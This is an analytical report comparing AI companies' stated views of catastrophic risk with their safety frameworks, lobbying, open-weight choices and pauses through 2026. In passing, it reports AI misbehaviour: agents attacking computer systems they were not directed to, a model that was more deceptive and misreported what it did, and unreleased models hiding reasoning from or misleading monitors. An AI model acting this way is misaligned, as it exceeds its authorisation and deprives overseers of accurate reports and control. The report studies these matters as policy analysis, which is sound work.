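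Mistral shows that a developer can withhold weights without fearing what people would do with them. The company made its name by publishing models, but in February 2024 it offered its new flagship, Mistral Large, only through paid access. In December 2025 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3. The institute quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, in 2024 as saying that talk of existential risk had "little scientific evidence" behind it, and he was still dismissing such warnings in 2026. His stated view of the danger hardly changed while the company's policy changed twice, so commercial reasons explain the changes much better than his view does.

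Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open models and generally say less about catastrophe. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that closed models give only a temporary advantage, and that openness wins respect and attracts talented people. Anthropic similarly says that its focus on safety helps it recruit. Z.ai's chief executive has been more outspoken about the danger than most Chinese developers. He signed the 2025 letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, yet his company publishes the weights of its main GLM models. He may think those models are too weak to be dangerous, or he may want a prohibition only if it binds everyone.

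### Whether the law should limit open weights

Companies' positions on legal limits follow what they publish more closely than what they say about danger:

| Developer | Weights it publishes | Position on legal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Asked for export limits on certain weights |
| OpenAI | Secondary or older models | Called open or closed "a false choice"; wanted any controls to help American models spread |
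| xAI | Older models | None from the company; Musk backed SB 1047, which worried open-model developers |
| Meta | Main models until 2026 | Opposed export controls and sought an exemption in the EU's AI Act |
| Mistral | Most of its main models | Lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act |
| DeepSeek | Main models | None recorded |

According to the Future of Life Institute, Mensch also believes that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win regulations that would lock out smaller competitors. In its recorded policy work, DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese standard on generative AI security, which covers training data and model safety but does not mention the risks of the most advanced models.

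Mensch's suspicion doesn't fit OpenAI or Google well. Neither asked for a ban on publishing capable models in its 2025 submission to the White House, and both opposed SB 1047. Both publish some weights, and they may also fear that a government with the power to ban open models would use that power on closed ones. Anthropic's request fits the suspicion better, but it covered exports of certain models and would have left Americans free to publish weights domestically.

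### Who has a safety framework

Voluntary commitments follow stated views more closely than open-weight decisions do. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023, and their companies were the first three developers to publish safety frameworks: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Because the signatures came first, this is a better test of whether views predict policies than most comparisons between the two. But these developers also had some of the most capable models, so they had the most to write about and attracted the most attention from officials.

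The other companies acted after governments asked them to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft as the summit opened. Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that neither had a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not joined the pledge, had none either. Mistral's failure is unsurprising because the company disputes the danger, but Z.ai's is harder to explain given what its chief executive signed.

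A company's home country predicts even better whether it has a framework. Of the institute's nine companies, the five with frameworks are all American, and the four without are Chinese or French. The institute points out that several companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so one published in 2026 may show only that a company obeys the law. The institute also attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation, which relies less on voluntary rules and public documents.

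### How strict the frameworks are

The institute's seven reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. It defines risk tiers, makes a named officer responsible and provides for outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures. OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety. Google DeepMind's framework does not make clear who can halt a release, and has no audit. Meta does not disclose its thresholds and gives its board no power over release. xAI sets thresholds but names nobody to enforce them, so the reviewers called them "effectively non-binding".

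Few of the five companies' thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has crossed one. None of the companies had run tests with human volunteers to measure how much the flagship models in the index would help someone cause harm. Only OpenAI said how its outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that testers finished after staff had already been using the model widely for some time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous.

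### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects from testing models to protecting their weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

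The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon each scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. Senior figures at each of the top four companies had signed the 2023 Statement. The chief executives of Inflection and Stability AI had also signed it, but their companies scored only 37 per cent each.

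Membership of the Frontier ModelForum, the industry body that works on severe risks, separated high-scoring companies from low-scoring ones more clearly. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Members may care more about safety, but they are also among the richest companies in the industry and can pay people to document what they do. The Forum also publishes technical reports, partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments.

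The scores measure disclosure, so a company could keep a promise but get no credit because it published no evidence. Companies that don't generate audio or images got full marks for labelling them, which largely explains the 92 per cent average on that measure. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Meta was one of them, though it publishes its main models and so has fewer weights to protect. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting weights as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies.

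Two indicators relate more closely to catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed they had tested for every danger the commitments listed, including biological weapons and systems that act on their own. They were also the only two credited with sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Google earned neither point, even though the head of its AI laboratory regularly warns about such dangers.

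### Comparing the scores with stated views

The table lists the newest grades next to the classes of stated view from the first section. The institute gives each company an overall score from 0 to 4.3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not make the White House commitments.

| Developer | Stated view | Safety framework | Current harms | Overall score, July 2026 | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
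| Anthropic | Often | B− | B− | 2.66 | 80% |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | C+ | C | 2.28 | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | Sometimes | C | C | 2.01 | 77% |
| xAI | Sometimes | D | F | 0.65 | – |
| Meta | Rarely | C− | D− | 1.32 | 67% |
| DeepSeek | Rarely | F | D− | 0.47 | – |
| Mistral | Disputes | F | F | 0.33 | – |

The rank correlation used earlier for positions on laws can be applied to these grades. With seven companies, it must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant.

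| Measure | Correlation with stated view | Correlation with closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on laws | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Safety framework grade | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Current harms grade | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Overall score | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Companies that stress the danger more have clearly better frameworks, even when Anthropic is excluded. Without Anthropic, the correlation between stated views and framework grades falls to 0.74, while the correlation between stated views and positions on laws disappears. xAI and Meta are an exception to the pattern, since Musk warns of catastrophe far more than Zuckerberg does but Meta has the better framework. Reliance on closed weights again predicts the grades almost as well as stated views do.

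The worked example earlier in the report suggested the opposite pattern, in which worried developers support common rules but seldom restrain themselves. Safety frameworks are probably an exception because they are easy to adopt. A company writes its own, chooses the thresholds and can change them when they become burdensome. It has no such control over a bill. Stated views may therefore predict voluntary commitments well because those commitments require so little.

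Some of the correlation with the index is circular. The overall score averages grades in six areas, including the information-sharing grade discussed in the first section. The institute's instructions call for a D in that area if a company's messaging "downplays risks", so a company could raise its overall score by warning about catastrophe more often, without changing anything else.

Leaving that area out removes the most obvious overlap. The average letter grades for the other five areas are 2.40 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI, 1.80 for Google DeepMind, 1.00 for Meta, 0.34 for xAI, 0.14 for DeepSeek and 0 for Mistral. The companies rank in the same order, so the correlation with stated views stays at 0.86.

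Grades in other areas also depend on what companies say, though less directly. A framework is a public statement about which catastrophes a company takes seriously, and a company that thinks they are fantasies has little to put in one. The existential safety grade depends partly on whether a company has published a strategy, and the reviewers gave Meta credit for starting to engage with the most serious risks. The current harms grade depends least on what leaders say, because it draws on safety tests and incidents involving real users. The correlation for that grade falls below the threshold for significance, mostly because of xAI. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images on a large scale, including images of children.

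Even that grade depends partly on the business model, because one of its indicators is whether a developer stops people from removing safeguards by further training, which a company that publishes weights can't do. The classification of developers' stated views also relies largely on evidence that the institute collected for the same reviewers, so a reviewer who had just read Mensch's remarks about catastrophe might have graded Mistral's other practices more harshly. To avoid this, one group of raters would have to classify the statements while another graded the frameworks without knowing which company had written them.

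## How positions changed within companies, 2015 to 2026

Developers that warn most about AI also tend to keep their weights private, so comparing developers with one another cannot separate the effect of their beliefs from that of their business models. Comparing one company's positions over time partly avoids this problem. Anthropic had the same chief executive in 2026 as in 2023 and still sold access to closed models, so a change of chief executive or business model cannot explain why its positions changed. If the policies it called for became stricter as its leaders came to see AI as more dangerous, that would be better evidence that views affect policy than a ranking of seven companies.

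A company's finances, rivals and political surroundings can all change within a few months, often at the same time, and so can its staff. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained in September 2024, and one of them, Greg Brockman, was on sabbatical. Daniel Kokotajlo told the magazine that half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within several months. When employees who worry about AI's dangers leave, a company's support for restricted release and regulation can weaken even if nobody has changed their mind.

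### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it said that artificial general intelligence should benefit everyone, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). By 2025 it was raising $40 billion and had to restructure by the end of the year to receive the full amount. Fortune reports that former employees accused it in a court brief of betraying the mission that had attracted them. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control of the commercial company.

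OpenAI's policy demands changed direction after 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. The same month, he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international body that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They cited existential risk, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. Yet OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 it offered the White House only a voluntary partnership.

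In 2026 OpenAI returned to its earlier demands. On 8 June Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation with the power to slow the most advanced AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026). OpenAI then joined an open letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, that urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Anthropic did not sign it, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026). On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

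Altman and Brockman's memo of 30 November proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as people became more capable and safety techniques more reliable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared standards, the more cautious companies would fall behind, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

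They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. To compare results, companies would have to test their models on the same text and allow for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model can break into a network or will obey instructions, which is a good reason to use other tests alongside it, as OpenAI proposes.

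The memo is stricter than OpenAI's position in 2025 but less specific than Altman's proposals in 2023. It contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, as the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Altman wanted a licensing agency in 2023, but the memo relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

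OpenAI's demands for regulation roughly followed its leaders' stated concern, with both high in 2023, lower in 2025 and high again in 2026. But the company's circumstances changed at the same times. In 2025 it needed $40 billion in funding, DeepSeek had just become a serious competitor, and the White House was asking how to preserve American dominance. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 came between the two periods of high concern and before any of these three pressures.

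### Anthropic

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power during training, or every three months if that came sooner. It also promised to pause if its safeguards were not good enough for what a model could do. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this framework with one that dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

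A company can revise its framework in good faith. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares such commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and then corrects. Karnofsky suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions. By that standard, the February revision did badly on the hardest question, which is how a company without a lead could stop if its models became too dangerous.

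The company did not say that AI had become safer when it dropped the pledge, and its leaders' warnings grew stronger over the following months, so a fall in perceived danger can't explain the decision. Competition can explain it, and would lead worried and unworried companies alike to drop such a pledge, as in the earlier worked example, where neither developer restricted itself alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to do more as the company scaled back its own promises. In June 2025 he asked only for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In an essay discussed by Lawfare, he advised governments to intervene "as surgically as possible".

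A year later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that policy moved far too slowly for the technology. He no longer thought transparency was enough and wanted the government to regulate AI models somewhat like aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Anthropic's own version of the proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds a requirement that developers protect their systems against theft by outsiders and staff.

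On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, as well as test the finished ones. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

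He also said he had not favoured a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. By 2026 he thought that even a year or two of extra research could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of the worked example, he was saying that both the probability of catastrophe, p, and the share of the risk that slowing down removes, a, had risen. The rise in a could have made his demands stricter even if his estimate of the danger had stayed the same.

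### The November proposals

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. In it, he gives five principles for a law that would apply only to companies developing the most advanced models. The table below compares each principle with the closest step Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess alignment, monitoring and security when they start training a model or using it internally, and report serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
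| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models; regulators can block training, internal use or release | Works with government testers in Britain and the United States |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's | Has begun working with evaluators, including the non-profit METR |
| Speed limit | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one | Waits 14 days |
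| Pacing | Regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety | Delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks |

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep developers liable for harm caused by their carelessness, but he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian countries must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country joined the pause. Zvi, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

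The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. A simple calculation shows how much it might slow a developer. Suppose that the next model would take W days to build with existing tools, and that a new model multiplies the speed of research by k. With no waiting period, the work takes W/k days. With a waiting period of w days, the developer works at the old speed for w days and then at the new speed. If w is less than W, the total is

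w + (W − w)/k = W/k + w(1 − 1/k)

The rule therefore adds w(1 − 1/k) days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays its successor by 45 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 7. The added delay cannot exceed the waiting period. If existing tools become good enough to build the next model in less than 90 days, models could follow one another at intervals shorter than the waiting period.

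Six weeks before publishing these proposals, Anthropic was circulating a much weaker bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on the draft on 16 October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part on state laws.

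Amodei's public view of the danger hardly changed between October and November, yet the policies in the bill and the essay were very different. He may have expected only a modest bill to pass before the election. The company's lobbyists may also have been pursuing its commercial interests while he wrote about its principles. His essays would have been a poor basis for predicting the company's lobbying.

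### What came before each change

The next table lists the main changes of 2026 alongside other events that might explain them.

| Change in position | Incidents and capability findings | Money, elections and competition |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone | None that made AI look safer | Competitors close behind |
| June: Altman and Pachocki ask for an international body; Amodei asks for power to block releases | Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May | Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, and OpenAI on 8 June |
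| September: OpenAI asks for mandatory rules; Amodei asks for a slowdown | OpenAI's agents break into another company in July; GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity on 1 September | Midterm elections eight weeks away |
| 30 November: Amodei publishes five principles; Altman and Brockman propose limits | METR reports on 5 November that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast; OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement | Elections on 3 November; Anthropic lists its shares on 19 November |

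The best evidence that the incidents affected the companies' positions comes from September. The July attack and the new cybersecurity rating had both come in the previous two months, whereas neither company had filed listing documents since June. In August, Zvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the attack had left many people far more alarmed. Amodei cited the attack as one of his reasons.

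The timing of the June statements fits better with when the companies filed for stock market listings. Altman and Pachocki published theirs the day OpenAI filed, and Amodei published his nine days after Anthropic filed. Neither company answered The Next Web's questions about the apparent conflict between its warnings and its new products.

Several developments coincided in November. After more than two months inside Anthropic, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had probably caused around 80 per cent of the speed-up. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach "High" for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. These findings concern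 the danger that Amodei's speed limit is meant to address. But by then voters had elected a Congress more likely to regulate AI, and companies had a stronger commercial reason to propose laws they could accept.

Tech Trenches argues that every warning in 2026 came next to a product launch or a financing event. That was hard to avoid because such events were frequent. The period from 1 June to 30 November included the three listing filings, the midterms, Anthropic's share sale and five large model launches by the two companies. On 87 of those 183 days, at least one of these events had happened in the preceding fortnight. Three statements made at random times would all have fallen on such days about one time in nine. Incidents were also frequent, so the same doubt applies to crediting them with every change.

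The listing explanation also fits poorly with the order of events. If Amodei had been warning about AI to raise the price of new shares, he had less reason to continue after 19 November, by which time Anthropic had sold them. But he made his most detailed demands eleven days later. The share price still mattered to him and his employees, however, and it fell below the listing price in early trading on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

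Competitive setbacks tend to come before companies loosen their positions. When Google was catching up in late 2025, Altman told staff that it was "critically important" for most of the research team to focus on reaching superintelligence, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges*. A few months later, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because of competitors. Most moves to stricter positions followed incidents or capability findings, which match the timing of the September changes much better than the financial calendar does.

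An incident can change a company's interests as well as its beliefs. After July, OpenAI faced angry officials and possible lawsuits, so it had reason to ask for rules and show restraint whatever its leaders thought about extinction. Anthropic's response is better evidence of its beliefs because another company had caused the incident, though Anthropic had had similar, less serious ones of its own. Success can also change both interests and beliefs. As AI grew more powerful, Amodei had more to fear and a richer company to protect. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he had become more forceful as AI advanced. Anthropic's annualised revenue had tripled between March and July 2025, to nearly $4.5 billion.

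### How the other developers responded

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI learned about the same incidents but changed their positions less. On 30 November Demis Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen. Neither statement committed a company to delay anything.

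In a February 2025 memo, by contrast, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop building "nanny products", according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google manager Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September 2026 of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google and Anthropic were describing the same development at the same time, but only Anthropic delayed a training run.

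Meta says little about catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but he also said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Elon Musk supported Amodei's September essay, but this placed no limit on xAI.

All four American developers in the institute's index that had not adopted Anthropic's proposals agreed to something weaker. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. VandeHei and Allen wrote in December that no new laws or real enforcement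 had followed. Companies with very different views of the danger all signed, so readers can learn almost nothing about any of them from the fact that it signed.

A company that secretly opposed a national slowdown could also have endorsed one in September with little risk of getting it, because the president had ruled it out. Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The pauses are better evidence of companies' positions because they took effect immediately.

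### Whether the pauses were costly signals

A pause is weaker evidence that a company's leaders fear catastrophe if an unworried company would be likely to pause too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leaders fear catastrophe. If 90 per cent of worried companies and 10 per cent of unworried ones would pause, seeing the company pause raises the observer's estimate to 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of unworried companies would pause, the estimate rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the cost of a pause isn't enough to show whether a company's leaders are worried.

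OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, about a month before customers expected it. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. Saachi Jain, who heads the company's safety systems team, said it also did not stay within its authorised scope well enough. The news came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

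The lost sales were probably modest. OpenAI went on selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps six weeks for an upgrade. Suppose that OpenAI takes in $4 billion a month, roughly Anthropic's average for the first nine months of 2026, and that GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised this by 5 per cent. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so the loss would be

$4 billion × 1.4 × 0.05 = $280 million

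A 1 per cent increase would make the loss $56 million, and a 10 per cent increase would make it $560 million. These figures exclude the cost of any training work on the model that OpenAI could not reuse. The delay doesn't seem to have left the company behind. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claimed a lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on several tests and set a price 20 per cent lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

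The decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes misbehaving agents seriously, but weak evidence that it fears extinction. A company with no fear of catastrophe might well have accepted the $280 million cost. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and after July, another public failure could have cost OpenAI far more.

OpenAI probably gave up more by pausing training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another incident, it stopped training its most capable models on tasks that use outside tools. Altman and Brockman later said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns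 of AI takeover* reports Brockman as saying that OpenAI had also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. Outsiders can't estimate the effect of that suspension without knowing how long it lasted.

OpenAI also had a legal reason to pause. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general who approved the restructuring had secured commitments about how the company would handle safety and security decisions. OpenAI could have breached those commitments by resuming too quickly after an attack by its own AI agents. A company that wasn't worried about the dangers of AI would have had to do something similar in the same position.

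Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a better signal because, according to Amodei, no incident forced it. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be about half of its lead. The company moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, out of well over 100 it was moving in total. It also held back the general release of some models until it could better detect misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

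Yet outsiders had never seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. The best evidence that the delay was real is the company's prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could have brought legal trouble. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had recently put off training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. But the weights are also the company's most valuable property, so a company unworried about AI's dangers might have delayed training for commercial reasons alone.

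Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added about $260 billion to the company's value, based on the number of shares implied by its listing. The rise doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing or that investors rewarded it, because investors had known about the delay for a month and funds that track a large share index had to buy the stock that day.

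The delay is also better evidence that Amodei was worried than of how worried he was. If a delay has few drawbacks, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent may accept it as readily as someone who puts the chance at 25 per cent.

### Criticism that the steps are too weak

Many critics think that companies would do far more if they believed their own warnings. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models. Anthropic answered that a model can be dangerous even if only its own staff use it, and said it might move more slowly "even when it costs us". Its own delay still allowed smaller-scale research.

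Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that Amodei's waiting periods would let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The calculation above supports him, since the rule delays a new model's use in research but doesn't limit how much the model speeds research up. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

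AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has yet specified that level. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Amodei's plan is much milder, so a company that feared such a ban would also have a reason to propose a plan like his.

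Zvi agrees with most of the five principles but worries about how companies would follow them. He thinks a developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He also says evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. For example, the evidence METR found most informative is mostly missing from its report on Anthropic because the company removed it.

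Other critics object to the power Amodei would give officials. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who could shut it down. A developer who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could still reject Amodei's proposals for this reason.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the November essay but thinks Anthropic's lobbying shows what it really wants. He said Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, the weak draft from October. That count must leave out export controls, because Amodei's essay backs three bills to restrict China's access to AI chips. Bullock proposes that someone write the strong safety bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to support or oppose it in public. He predicts Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, whereas Amodei says passing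 one will be among his top priorities.
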